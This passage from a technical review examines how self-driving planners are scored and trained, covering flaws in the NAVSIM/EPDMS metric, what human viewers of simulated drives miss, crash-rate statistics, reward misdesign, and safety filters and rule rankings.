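The human drivers lose almost nothing except on progress, which gives them a score of $(5 \times 0.875 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.948$. The model loses marks for a collision in at least 0.7% of scenes, or roughly 85 of the 12,146, but makes up for them by getting further along the road. Multiplying by the safety terms works like a hard limit within a scene, but not in an average over many scenes. The recorded traffic was reacting to the human driver and can't react to the model, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the model but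 doesn't make the extra progress worth having.

Rao and colleagues found that in 55% of the scenes where they kept any alternatives, at least one scored higher than the human's path. When the human's path scored below 95, the shortfall almost always came from progress alone. The best alternative gained 4.65 points on average, equivalent to about 11 percentage points of progress. In many scenes, their model is therefore learning to go further in four seconds than the human driver did. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the human was going slowly, which the formula does not take into account.

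### What EPDMS counts as good driving

The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS, which is now the most common stand-in for human judgment of a planned path. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveWLA*, give its weights:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}.$$

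The new safety terms measure whether the car drives in the right direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). LK measures lane keeping. HC and EC measure comfort, and EC does so by checking that successive plans are consistent.

Song and colleagues explain that a car scores 0 for lane keeping if it is more than half a metre from the lane centre for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. The progress score is the distance travelled divided by the distance a simple rule-based planner would cover, capped at 1.

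A lane-keeping failure costs 2/16 of the score, or 0.125. Losing 0.4 of progress costs $5 \times 0.4/16$, which is also 0.125. Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead, and every score except lane keeping and progress is perfect:

| What the driver does | Progress | Lane keeping | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges out and passes | 1.0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Crawls up behind | 0.7 | 1 | 0.906 |
| Crawls more slowly | 0.6 | 1 | 0.875 |
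| Stays put | 0.0 | 1 | 0.688 |

The driver who edges out scores less than the one who crawls, unless crawling gives up more than 40% of the available progress. The time limit makes this worse, because a driver who gives the stopped car plenty of room and passes slowly is more likely to fail than one who hurries. Two cars that are each 4.5 m long are alongside each other for 9 m of travel, which takes 1.8 seconds at 5 m/s and 2.25 seconds at 4 m/s, not counting the time spent moving out and back.

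The trade-off between progress and near misses is equally odd, because each has a weight of 5. A car that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check scores 0.688, the same as a car that never moves.

### The waiver for what the human driver did

NAVSIM's developers have since added a filter. If the human driver scored zero on some measure in a scene, every plan for that scene gets full marks on it:

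$$\tilde{s}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_m^{\text{human}} = 0,\\ s_m & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The filter is meant to avoid false penalties where the map labels are wrong or the situation called for breaking a rule, according to *DriveFuture* (2026). It covers every term except EC (*WA-JEPA*, 2026), but doesn't apply to the synthetic follow-up scenes in the benchmark's second stage. An early version of the code handled the filter incorrectly, so *DriveFuture* marks scores from before the correction with an asterisk. Under the corrected rules, the highest score on the standard test scenes is 91.7, from *WA-JEPA* in August 2026. Rao and colleagues reached 91.3 in November.

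If the recorded driver edged out around the stopped car, the waiver corrects the ranking in the table, because edging out now scores 1.0 and crawling still scores 0.906. If the recorded driver waited, a plan that edges out still loses 0.125, even if edging out is sensible. The scoring of good driving in a scene therefore depends on what one driver did there.

The waiver also rarely helps with the progress score, because it applies only when the human scores exactly zero. A driver who slows down for a good reason might score 0.6, and a faster plan would still score higher.

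The scoring rule can also excuse real violations. Song and colleagues found that human drivers averaged 0.97 for obeying traffic lights on the test scenes. Some of the failures may be labelling errors, but in any scene where the human failed, a plan that really runs a red light still gets full marks for obeying it.

This matters more when developers use the score for training. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (2026) traces the filter through the code that prepares labels for GTRS, a planner that learns to score a long list of candidate paths. If the human driver failed a check in a scene, the code overwrites the label for that check with a pass for every path on the list. The filter was meant to treat sensible plans fairly, but here it teaches the planner that no path in the scene could have broken the rule.

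### How often does a person agree with the score?

Song and colleagues began by scoring the human drivers in NAVSIM without the waiver. The drivers were close to perfect on collisions and staying on the road, but averaged 0.90 on lane keeping in the training scenes and 0.87 in the test scenes. Lane keeping is scored as pass or fail, so these trained drivers failed it in about one test scene in eight. On progress, they averaged 0.88 in the training scenes and 0.87 in the test scenes.

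To find out whether the drivers or the formula were at fault, Song and colleagues built pairs from the human's path and a path from a standard library. There were two kinds:

- In 663 lane-versus-progress pairs, one path failed lane keeping but made at least 0.2 more progress than the other. Sometimes this was the human's path and sometimes the library's.
- In 503 progress-only pairs, the human had made unusually little progress, the library path made at least 0.2 more, and both were perfect on everything else.

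The annotator chose the human's path in 91.7% of the lane-versus-progress pairs, whether the human had left the lane or stayed in it. The annotator chose the human's path in 60.4% of the progress-only pairs, so slower driving was often, but far from always, right.

EPDMS agreed with the annotator on 41.4% of all pairs, which is worse than chance. This isn't a fair estimate of its general accuracy, because Song and colleagues deliberately looked for scenes where they expected it to fail. In the progress-only pairs, the faster path always has the higher score, so EPDMS was bound to be wrong in all 304 cases where the annotator chose the slower one. The waiver would correct many of the lane-keeping errors but wouldn't correct any of these 304 errors.

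They then trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters as the judge. Its inputs are three camera views joined together, a map with both paths drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the two sub-scores in question. It agreed with the annotator on 76.0% of the pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training. On the progress-only pairs, however, GPT-5 reached 82% when its instructions included advice from the annotator's guidelines. Much of the untrained models' shortfall may have come from lacking a description of what this annotator was looking for.

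Always choosing the human's path would have matched the annotator in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78%, slightly more than the judge's 76%. The judge doesn't know which path the human drove, but it may have learned to favour paths that look as if a person drove them. For training, Song and colleagues labelled the human's path as better in every lane-versus-progress pair without checking them, and had GPT-5 label the rest. A judge could do well on such data by recognising the human's path, but that would be much less useful for comparing two plans from a machine, which is what a developer needs to do.

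The order of the paths also affects the judge's choice, which changed in 18% of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped paths A and B. The judge's accuracy barely changed, because the swap corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, but it could have agreed with the annotator in both orders on only about 67% of pairs.

The annotator was one person, the study's main author, who labelled the entire test set and dropped any pair too ambiguous to judge. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether other people would agree. In the driving study by Bhatia and colleagues, even the most popular policy lost 43% of the votes against one rival. When people are split that closely on a pair, there may be no right answer for a judge to find.

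### What the substitutes leave out

A formula is attractive because it can score far more paths than people can. Rao and colleagues kept about 3,000 scored paths for each of more than 100,000 scenes. A person who spent five seconds on each path would need about 50 years without a break to score them all.

People's errors in judging clips are partly random, so collecting more answers helps to cancel them out. However, a formula that penalises a driver for passing a stopped car slowly will do so every time, and more labels only reinforce that error in the network. A vision-language model probably makes both kinds of error. Some look random, such as those that depend on the order of the paths, but others will recur whenever it misreads the same kind of scene. Song and colleagues note that their judge sees a single moment, so it can go wrong when a traffic light is about to change.

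A fixed formula also sets in advance the trade-offs that human comparisons were meant to reveal. EPDMS uses the same weights for everybody, so a network trained on it learns a single compromise that no passenger chose. Some researchers are trying to account for individual preferences again. Yang and colleagues describe Drive My Way, a method that adapts a driving model to a person's habits and spoken wishes, and Song and colleagues mention a benchmark that adjusts the sub-scores to suit different driving styles.

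It also becomes harder to tell whether training has worked. Shang and colleagues trained on PDMS and reported their main result in PDMS, so the gain shows mainly that the network got better at what the formula measures. In a second test, run in a different simulator, their model completed 31% of the routes successfully, about the same as the best of the four older models they compared it with. The test by Xu and colleagues is more informative because human raters scored the results, while the training pairs came from Gemini.

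A developer could let the formula score the easy cases, such as a plan that drives into a wall, and ask people only about the scenes where the formula is least trustworthy. A good place to start would be the scenes in which a faster path outscores the human driver's. Asking people to compare the two paths in a few hundred of these scenes would take no more answers than the small driving studies collected, and would show how often passengers want the extra progress.

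## What do viewers of a simulated drive fail to judge?

Going back to human viewers helps only if they can tell when a drive is dangerous. An appendix to the driving study by Bhatia and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Policy D was the one that heads towards other cars and obstacles, yet about half of the viewers thought it had a lower risk of a collision than each of its rivals:

| Rival | Share who thought D had the lower risk |
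|---|---|
| A (slow) | 50% |
| B (fast) | 45% |
| C (conservative) | 45% |
| E (overtakes when it can) | 50% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so none of them differs clearly from 50%. Even policy C, which the researchers designed to avoid collisions, beat D by only 55% to 45%.

Answers like these could have put a bad policy on the road. Policy D failed both of the researchers' target sets only because people found it slower than B. It met the minimum score for collision risk in each set. It also met the combined requirement for aggressiveness and collision risk, which E narrowly missed.

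Inattention is an obvious possible explanation, since the viewers were doing a small paid task online, but at most 22% of them were guessing when they compared the speeds of B and C. B was quicker, and 89% said so. That leaves at most 11% who guessed wrong, and half of all guesses would be wrong. If the same share had guessed about collision risk and everyone else had recognised D as the riskier policy, D would have got no more than 11% of the votes.

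The clips may not have shown the danger clearly. People watched from above, where the gap between two cars is easy to see but the speed at which it closes is probably harder to judge. One of the three worlds was an empty road, so D had nothing to head towards, and the drives in the other two were short. In the Reasonable Crowd videos, a different collection of simulated drives, annotators could not always see whether a collision had occurred.

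Or perhaps D drove fairly safely. The policies maximise weighted sums of features such as progress, lane position and closeness to other objects, so the other terms in D's sum may have kept it from crashing. People rated D at least as predictable as every rival, which would be surprising if it often swerved at cones. Bhatia and colleagues don't report how often each policy crashed, so it is unclear whether the viewers were wrong. If D never hit anything in the clips, they may have judged the clips correctly without knowing how D would drive on a busier road.

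A developer could narrow down what viewers fail to judge by having the simulator log every contact and the smallest gap in each clip, and by showing the same drives from the driver's seat. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), fifty people rated the safety of simulated drives from 1 to 5, first on a screen and then in a virtual-reality headset, from outside the car and from the driver's seat. Their ratings depended partly on how complex the scene was and on whether they could control the car's speed. Everyone saw the views in the same order, so practice could explain part of any difference in ratings between views.

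### Crashes that never appear in a clip

Even a perfect viewer can't judge a crash that doesn't happen. Suppose a policy crashes in a share $p$ of clips, and the clips are independent of each other. The chance of seeing $n$ clips without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest crash rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

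By the rule of three, after $n$ clips without a crash, we can be 95% confident that the policy crashes in fewer than about $3/n$ of clips.

Astudillo and colleagues used 220 clips in their driving test. If we assume each covered 150 m, they add up to 33 km of driving. Even if no clip contained a crash, the true crash rate could still be 1.4% of clips, or one every 11 km, which is nearly four crashes a day for someone who drives 15,000 km a year.

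Even this is too optimistic, because the rule requires all the clips to come from one policy. The search spread its clips over many settings, and the one it finally recommends may have appeared in only a few. The exact bound is 26% after ten clean clips and 95% after one. Rerunning a setting would only reproduce the same clip, because nothing in the scene is random.

To show with 95% confidence that a policy crashes less than once per million kilometres, a developer would need three million kilometres of driving without a crash. That is 20 million ten-second clips, which would take more than six years to watch without a break. The simulator can detect collisions without a human viewer, but it would still have to simulate the full distance.

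Better queries don't remove this limit. They reveal more about what the viewer wants, but not about how often a policy crashes. Asking fewer queries also leaves the developer with less evidence about crashes, because the viewer sees less driving. If a better method needed only 30 queries instead of 110, the viewer would see 60 clips covering 9 km. Seeing no crashes in that distance would still be consistent with a rate of one crash every 3 km.

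Developers can learn more from each clip by staging dangerous scenes. The crash rate on the road is a sum over types of hazard:

$$\text{crashes per km} = \sum_i (\text{encounters with hazard } i \text{ per km}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{hazard } i).$$

Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once every 100,000 km. A developer simulates 100 varied versions of this, and the policy avoids the child every time. The rule of three puts its failure rate below about 3% per encounter, or fewer than one such crash every 3.3 million km. The policy would need about 10 million km of ordinary driving to encounter 100 such children.

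This shortcut requires knowing how often the hazard occurs, which the staged scenes can't show. The frequency can also depend on the policy, since a car that follows closely will get into more emergencies than one that leaves more room. The sum includes only the hazards that somebody thought of or a program generated.

Staged scenes also need a sensible definition of failure. Birchler and colleagues describe two simulated drives that pass a widely used test because the car stays in its lane. In one, the car ignores a speed bump and heads for solid posts at 50 km/h. In the other, it crosses a red light. People can help because most would object to either drive if they saw it, but they can't always settle whether a drive failed. In the second drive, for example, Birchler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the light was already red when the car reached it.

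### From the screen to the car

People also have to judge qualities that do appear in a clip, such as speed, comfort and how risky the driving feels. Researchers use two standards to test whether these judgments carry over from a simulator to a real vehicle. A simulator has absolute validity for a judgment if people give the same ratings in both. It has relative validity if the ratings differ but follow the same pattern. For example, if people find one manoeuvre rougher than another in the car, they also find it rougher, by a similar margin, in the simulator.

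Relative validity is enough for comparisons if the simulator shifts every rating by the same amount, because a person only has to say which drive is better. But a simulator may also weaken some sensations more than others, which can change which drive most people choose even when they still rank the drives correctly on speed and on comfort. Suppose that in a real car, passengers rate a fast drive 1 unit above a gentle one for its speed and 2 units below it for its rough cornering. Under the logistic rule with $\lambda = 1$, 27% of passengers would choose the fast drive. If a screen conveys only 40% of the roughness, the penalty for roughness falls to 0.8 units, and 55% of viewers would choose the fast drive.

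Motion sickness seems to work this way. *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research* compared a car with a simulator that physically moves the person to imitate the forces in a car. Sickness began after a similar time in both, and changes in driving style affected it in a similar way, but the effect was stronger in the car. The correlation between the two was 0.57. The researchers think the simulator caused less sickness because it scales down the motion, and they suggest multiplying its results by a conversion factor. The factor would have to be worked out for each simulator. The results apply to people who aren't looking at the road.

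People watching a clip on a laptop feel no acceleration, but reproducing all of it in a simulator doesn't always make comfort ratings more realistic. When a moving-base simulator reproduced about half of the real acceleration, passengers rated the comfort of lane changes and braking much as people on a test track did. With the full sideways acceleration, they rated the sharper lane changes much less comfortable than people on the track did. This is probably because people underestimate their speed in a simulator, so the full force feels too strong for the speed they think they are going.

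Viewers can also overestimate risk. In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) collected ratings at 13 points on a 180 km route in New Zealand. Thirteen people drove the route, 10 rode as passengers, and 14 watched videos filmed from the driver's perspective. At each point, a tone prompted them to rate the risk from 1 to 10. On average, the video viewers gave the highest ratings and the drivers the lowest, a significant difference (p = 0.021).

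Everyone in a self-driving car is a passenger, so the comparison between passengers and viewers is more relevant. Their average ratings didn't differ significantly (p = 0.698), which is mildly encouraging, but a comparison of groups of 10 and 14 people could easily miss a difference as large as the typical spread between people. The differences between the three groups also varied from place to place, so no single correction would convert one group's ratings into another's.

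Starkey and Charlton also describe earlier work from 2014, in which people rated the same roads as riskier in photos than on video, and riskier on video than when driving. The ratings generally followed the roads' measured risk, but people overrated the risk of curves and narrow roads and underrated the risk of junctions, roadside poles and ditches. If viewers of simulated drives make the same mistakes, they will favour policies that drive carefully in bends over policies that drive carefully at junctions.

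Feeling in control may explain part of the gap between drivers and viewers. Starkey and Charlton cite a 1999 experiment by Horswill and McKenna in which everyone watched the same footage and chose a speed. People who imagined themselves as the driver chose to go 10.0 km/h faster than the car in the footage, while those who imagined themselves as a passenger chose 6.3 km/h faster. So a query should tell people which role they are in, as the overall question in Bhatia and colleagues' study did.

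Viewers' ratings also depend on whether they believe a car is driving itself. In *Autonomy bias*, researchers showed 1,133 people eight clips each of pedestrians crossing in front of cars. Humans drove all the cars, but the researchers described a random half of each person's clips as showing self-driving cars. On average, people rated those clips as slightly less safe and comfortable, though the effect varied widely between people. This bias would matter little when both clips in a query carry the same label, but it could distort a comparison between a policy and a human driver.

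Asking more people makes the average steadier but doesn't remove errors that they share. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data and code underlying the online perceived risk study*, collected more than 140,000 ratings of simulated traffic from 2,164 people. With this much data, a developer can measure very precisely how risky traffic looks on a screen, but can find out whether it feels equally risky in a car only by putting people in cars.

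### What passengers can't see from inside

Even a passenger in a real vehicle may not know why it behaves as it does. For *Driving Style* (2019), researchers from the University of Warwick and Jaguar Land Rover gave 43 people rides in driverless pods, in a Coventry warehouse laid out like a town centre. For 22 of them, the pod crept out at junctions as if checking for traffic. For the other 21, it behaved as if it already had the second pod's location, either driving straight through or stopping for a pod that the passenger couldn't yet see. Everyone took four rides of about four minutes each and filled in a trust questionnaire after every ride.

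Trust didn't differ significantly between the two styles (p = 0.20), although the trial had only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. Trust rose over the four rides with both styles, so first impressions may poorly predict what people will think of a car they use every day. The trial had no simulated version, so we can't tell whether people watching a screen would have answered differently. But some passengers complained about sharp turns and acceleration around corners, which a clip filmed from above would hardly convey.

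The pods' caution was also staged. They followed scripted routes and made no decisions at the junctions, but only ten people said they suspected this. One passenger thought the creeping was probably meant to inspire confidence, and another felt uneasy when a pod took a corner without seeming to look. Passengers couldn't tell from either behaviour what the pod could detect. They came to trust the pods because nothing went wrong, but four uneventful rides are very weak evidence of how likely a crash is.

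### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

If people struggle to judge a clip, a developer might prefer to record their driving and copy it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people would like the result. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, they rode parts of the route as passengers and rated four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

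Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four tasks. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* later noted that the preferred styles were, on average, more defensive than people's own (p = 0.012). The p-value overstates the evidence because the test treated about 60 pairs of scores from 15 people as independent. The effect was significant when a slow car forced a lane change in front of faster traffic and in a left turn at a junction. In a simpler lane change, people on average preferred a style more aggressive than their own, partly because several of them had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car.

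Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One participant, watching a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have.

The simulator did not move, and Basu and colleagues note that this may have affected people's sense of speed. People may have driven more aggressively than they would on a real road, which would exaggerate the difference between how they drive and how they want to be driven. Or they may have accepted faster rides than they would in a real car, which would hide some of that difference.

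Later work supports the main finding, with exceptions. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), most people preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic over a replay of their own driving. They again failed to recognise their own style, and gave it mediocre ratings. Some people did prefer to be driven as they drive. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a system that learns a person's style and can then drive more or less aggressively than that person. In its user study, the style people preferred was related to how they drove, but also to their personality and how similar the car's driving seemed to their own. Older people may be another exception, as some have preferred a car that drives faster than they do.

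These results favor comparisons, because people can choose between two rides without having to demonstrate or describe the style they want. They can't demonstrate a style they don't use, and if asked to describe it, they may describe how they mistakenly think they drive. However, most of the evidence that people choose a gentler ride comes from simulators, so a developer still has to check how gentle they want the ride to be in a real car.

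### Style after safety

A defender of comparisons could reply that nobody should use them to judge crash risk, and that engineers should make every policy safe by other means before passengers choose a driving style. Basu and colleagues start from this position. They argue that a car can reach its destination and meet its safety constraints in many ways, and somebody has to decide which one people want.

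Choosing a policy from viewers' comparisons works when safety doesn't depend on their answers. If a team has tested five finished policies separately and would be happy to release any of them, viewers' inability to see crash risk does little harm, because the worst result is a ride that people dislike. The same is true when the team uses comparisons to tune comfort within fixed limits that keep every available setting safe.

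Several of the methods in use don't meet this condition. In Astudillo and colleagues' test, the comparisons help set how close the car gets before it starts avoiding a collision. Bhatia and colleagues required the winning policy to meet a standard based on people's opinions of collision risk. Fine-tuning a neural driving model on preferences can change the whole network, so the results of earlier safety tests no longer apply.

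Style is also hard to separate from safety. Basu and colleagues measured how defensive a style was by features such as the distance to the car in front, the time gap, and the speed at junctions, all of which affect how badly an emergency ends. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s when the one in front brakes at 8 m/s², and the one behind reacts half a second later and manages only 6 m/s². The car behind needs a gap of about 25.5 m to avoid a crash. A one-second gap is 25 m, so it would hit the car in front, whereas a two-second gap is 50 m and would let it stop with 24 m to spare.

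Viewers can't easily judge whether a car follows at a safe distance, because in nearly every clip nobody brakes hard enough to test the gap. When two cars follow at different distances, both look safe, and the closer one seems to keep up better with the traffic. A team that wants passengers to choose the gap should therefore test the shortest option under hard braking before asking anyone which they prefer.

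## Can safety be protected from being traded for speed?

A team that tests the shortest following gap before offering it to passengers makes one safety decision for them. A weighted sum still allows safety to be traded for progress. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for every kilometre of progress and subtracts 100 for a crash. A car that crashes once every 100 km then scores zero on average, the same as a parked car. A car that crashes once every 150 km scores higher, so a program that maximises this reward will send it out if it can't find anything better. The two weights imply that one crash per 100 km is acceptable, even though nobody decided that.

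### Finding the exchange rate

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this into a test for any reward function. The tester scores three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway there, and one in which the car stays parked. If the parked car's score lies between the other two, there is some chance of success $p$ at which the formula rates driving and staying parked equally:

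$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

This is the indifference point. It means $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. Multiplying $p/(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}$ by the trip length gives the kilometres per crash.

One published reward for crossing a junction gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful left turn covers 20 m and scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until time runs out scores −1. Turning and waiting therefore score the same on average when the probability of a successful turn, $p$, is about 0.83. At that rate, the car crashes once for every five successful turns, or once every 110 m. Some of this leniency comes from the penalty for waiting, but without that penalty the figure would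 still be only 260 m.

Knox and colleagues were able to apply the test to nine published reward functions. Seven scored the crash above the parked car, so they had no indifference point, and the strictest of the nine allowed a crash every 1.02 km. In one of the seven, a car doing 5 m/s earned about 5 points every tenth of a second and lost 10 points for a collision, so the penalty equalled the points from a fifth of a second of driving. The crash also ended the drive, but a car that crashed halfway still finished with about 600 points, compared with −50 for the parked car. Another of the seven was for a racing game, which they say shouldn't be held to road standards.

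American law lets sober 16- and 17-year-olds drive but not drunk ones, so the crash rate that society tolerates presumably lies between theirs. Knox and colleagues estimate that even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager would be acceptable. This implies that a drunk teenager drives very roughly 2,000 km per crash. Knox and colleagues assume that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would drive roughly 75,000 km per crash. To set the limit at the sober teenager's rate, the formula at the start of this section would need a crash penalty of 75,000 instead of 100.

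The average driver does much better. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 3.29 trillion miles of driving in the US, or one every 858,000 km. If the average crash involves two vehicles, each car is in one about every 430,000 km, not counting unreported bumps.

Small crash penalties have a practical use early in training. A program that is still learning crashes constantly, so if the penalty is too large, it may learn never to move, because staying still scores better than driving badly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The low penalty is then a temporary training aid and doesn't define good driving.

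### Rewarding the means instead of the end

The first of Knox and colleagues' seven other checks is whether a reward measures outcomes or behaviour that usually leads to them. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 rewarded heuristics such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking, or not changing lanes. These rewards can backfire. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the cars failed to take the best line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

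Lane keeping has also been an objective in much of the work on comparisons. Viewers who judge it separately will accurately report which car stayed closer to the centre of the lane, whether or not staying there was a good choice.

Even a measure of progress can mislead. A taxi that always stops exactly halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but most passengers would much prefer the second. Other checks test for outcomes that the reward omits or counts twice, and for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect progress points.

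The researchers also asked how the teams had chosen their published weights. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the program learned to drive satisfactorily. A crash penalty chosen this way reflects what helped one program to learn, so it is not evidence of how much risk anybody would accept.

### Testing a utility learned from comparisons

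Knox and colleagues say their checks can also partly evaluate learned rewards. The indifference test suits learned rewards well. Comparisons don't determine a latent score's zero or units, but neither affects $p$, which depends only on ratios of score differences.

Suppose a model fitted to viewers' answers scores a successful 1 km trip at 2, a parked car at 0 and a crash at −6, in units of the viewers' noise. Then $p = 6/8$, or three successes per crash, which is a crash every 3.5 km. To match the sober teenager, the crash would have to score about −150,000.

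No realistic number of comparisons could produce that estimate, because severe outcomes are hard to place on a latent scale. Misclicks make it harder. With a gap of 6, the logistic rule predicts that people will choose the crash over the parked car about once in 400 answers, so if people misclick that often, even a much larger gap will be estimated at about 6. The crash penalty that a developer learns from pairs of clips may therefore depend mostly on how often people misclick.

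The developer could instead ask about gambles, such as whether a car that crashes once in 75,000 trips is better than no car. But that is a question about statistics, so watching a clip doesn't help anyone answer it. It seems better to set the crash term from accident data and public policy, and to use comparisons for everything else.

### Multiplying by zero

NAVSIM's scores multiply everything else by zero after an at-fault crash, but the extended score, EPDMS, still allows safety to be traded for speed. Under EPDMS, a car that never moves but is otherwise perfect gets 0.688, while a perfect drive gets 1 and an at-fault crash gets 0. A policy that drives perfectly with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes therefore matches the stationary car's average score at $p = 0.688$, which is only about 2.2 perfect four-second scenes for every crash.

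The zero also applies only within a scene, which is how the best model could outscore human drivers despite its collisions. A developer can fix this by applying the safety test to each policy as a whole, rejecting any whose crash rate over all the test drives exceeds a limit and comparing the rest on progress. But it takes an enormous number of drives to establish that a crash rate is low.

### Limits first, preferences afterwards

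Another remedy is to build the limit into the car. A safety filter sits between the driving policy and the controls. At each moment it takes the command that the policy wants and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. A common condition is

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $h$ measures how far the car is from danger, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance to a stopped lorry, minus a margin, the car may close in at no more than $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, it may approach at 10 m/s when it has 20 m to spare and at 2 m/s when it has 4 m. It slows down as it gets nearer and never uses up the margin.

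A larger $\alpha$ lets the car brake later but makes it brake harder, so the constant affects safety as well as driving style. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a car approaching at 10 m/s has to brake at 5 m/s² when the filter intervenes. With $\alpha = 1$, it can wait until it has 10 m left, but then it has to brake at 10 m/s², which is about the most that tyres can manage on a dry road. A passenger could reasonably choose $\alpha$ within a range that engineers have tested, but the range would have to shrink in the rain.

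*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (Cosner, Tucker and colleagues, 2021) tests tuning such a filter with preferences, on a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. The filter has extra margins because the robot misjudges where the obstacles are and doesn't move exactly as commanded. Four numbers set these margins and how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle. With margins calculated for the worst case, the simulated robot was safe but failed to make progress towards its goal.

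They then let a user compare runs and label them safe or unsafe. The search tried three settings per round, for 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors. It avoided settings it predicted the user would label unsafe, but wasn't guaranteed to exclude them. It found settings that took the robot between the obstacles. In simulation, the robot did this with "only minor safety violations".

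This approach worked for the robot, but the results are a warning for cars. The worst-case calculation gave 0.485 for one of the margins, but the search only included values up to 0.05, so the user could not have chosen the guaranteed setting. After the laboratory rounds, the preferred value was zero. The user's preferences had set the safety margin itself and traded some of it for progress. At the robot's top speed of 0.3 m/s, this probably risks only a bump. Cosner and colleagues list autonomous vehicles as future work, but using the same procedure there would bring back the trade between safety and speed that the filter was meant to prevent.

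In *Personalized Autonomous Driving via Optimal Control with Clearance Constraints from Questionnaires*, Lim, Kim and Kim (2026) use preferences to add limits rather than loosen them. Users fill in a questionnaire on how much room the car should leave another vehicle, in steps of 5 m, depending on that vehicle's size, speed, position and manoeuvre. The planner computes several possible manoeuvres in parallel, all of which keep the preferred clearances, and picks the one that keeps the car's speed closest to 60 km/h.

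The new planner drove 30 simulated trips of 30 seconds each, in traffic moving at 12.5 m/s with 15 m gaps between vehicles. It kept the preferred clearances 100% of the time, mostly by staying behind the traffic at an average of 12.5 m/s. Two planners that ignored the questionnaire averaged 16 to 17 m/s and kept the clearances 52% and 57% of the time. With 25 m gaps, the new planner overtook more often and averaged 15.95 m/s. A third planner kept the same clearances although it wasn't given them, and was slightly faster at 16.24 m/s, but it had failed to complete the denser scenario. The questionnaire answers came from a person playing an assumed type of driver, so the experiment shows that the planner follows a questionnaire, but not whether real passengers would be happier with the ride.

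A preferred clearance may not be safe. The planner predicts that other vehicles will keep a constant velocity, and it limits its own braking to 4 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 12.5 m/s, the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², and the planner reacts after half a second, it needs a gap of 16 m to avoid a collision. A developer should use the larger of the preferred and safe gaps, so a passenger who asks for 10 m would get 16 m in this case.

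Limits also fail when the car can't satisfy them. If somebody cuts in 5 m ahead, the car is already too close, and no plan can widen the gap instantly. Lim and colleagues include a slack variable, which lets the planner break a limit when necessary. The planner did so 0.14% of the time in the test with wider gaps. With several limits, the planner also needs a rule for which to break first.

### Ranking the rules

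One way to keep safety from being traded for speed is to use a rulebook, which ranks rules by importance. Each rule has a formula for how badly a drive violates it. To compare two drives, the computer finds the most important rule each one violates and prefers the drive for which that rule is less important. If that rule is the same for both, the computer prefers the drive that violates it less. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes this as choosing the "lesser evil", such as crossing a line to avoid an obstacle.

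*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested an expert rulebook against human judgments. Most of the researchers worked at Motional, a self-driving car company. They built 92 traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each, 576 drives in all. Sixty-five annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and to pass a test on easy pairs. They made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

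Experts ranked the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing the data. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranked first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying in the drivable area. The rest covered clearances, yielding, driving on the correct side, the speed limit and staying in lane. The average drive violated four rules, and only about 4% violated none, so the annotators were usually choosing between flawed drives.

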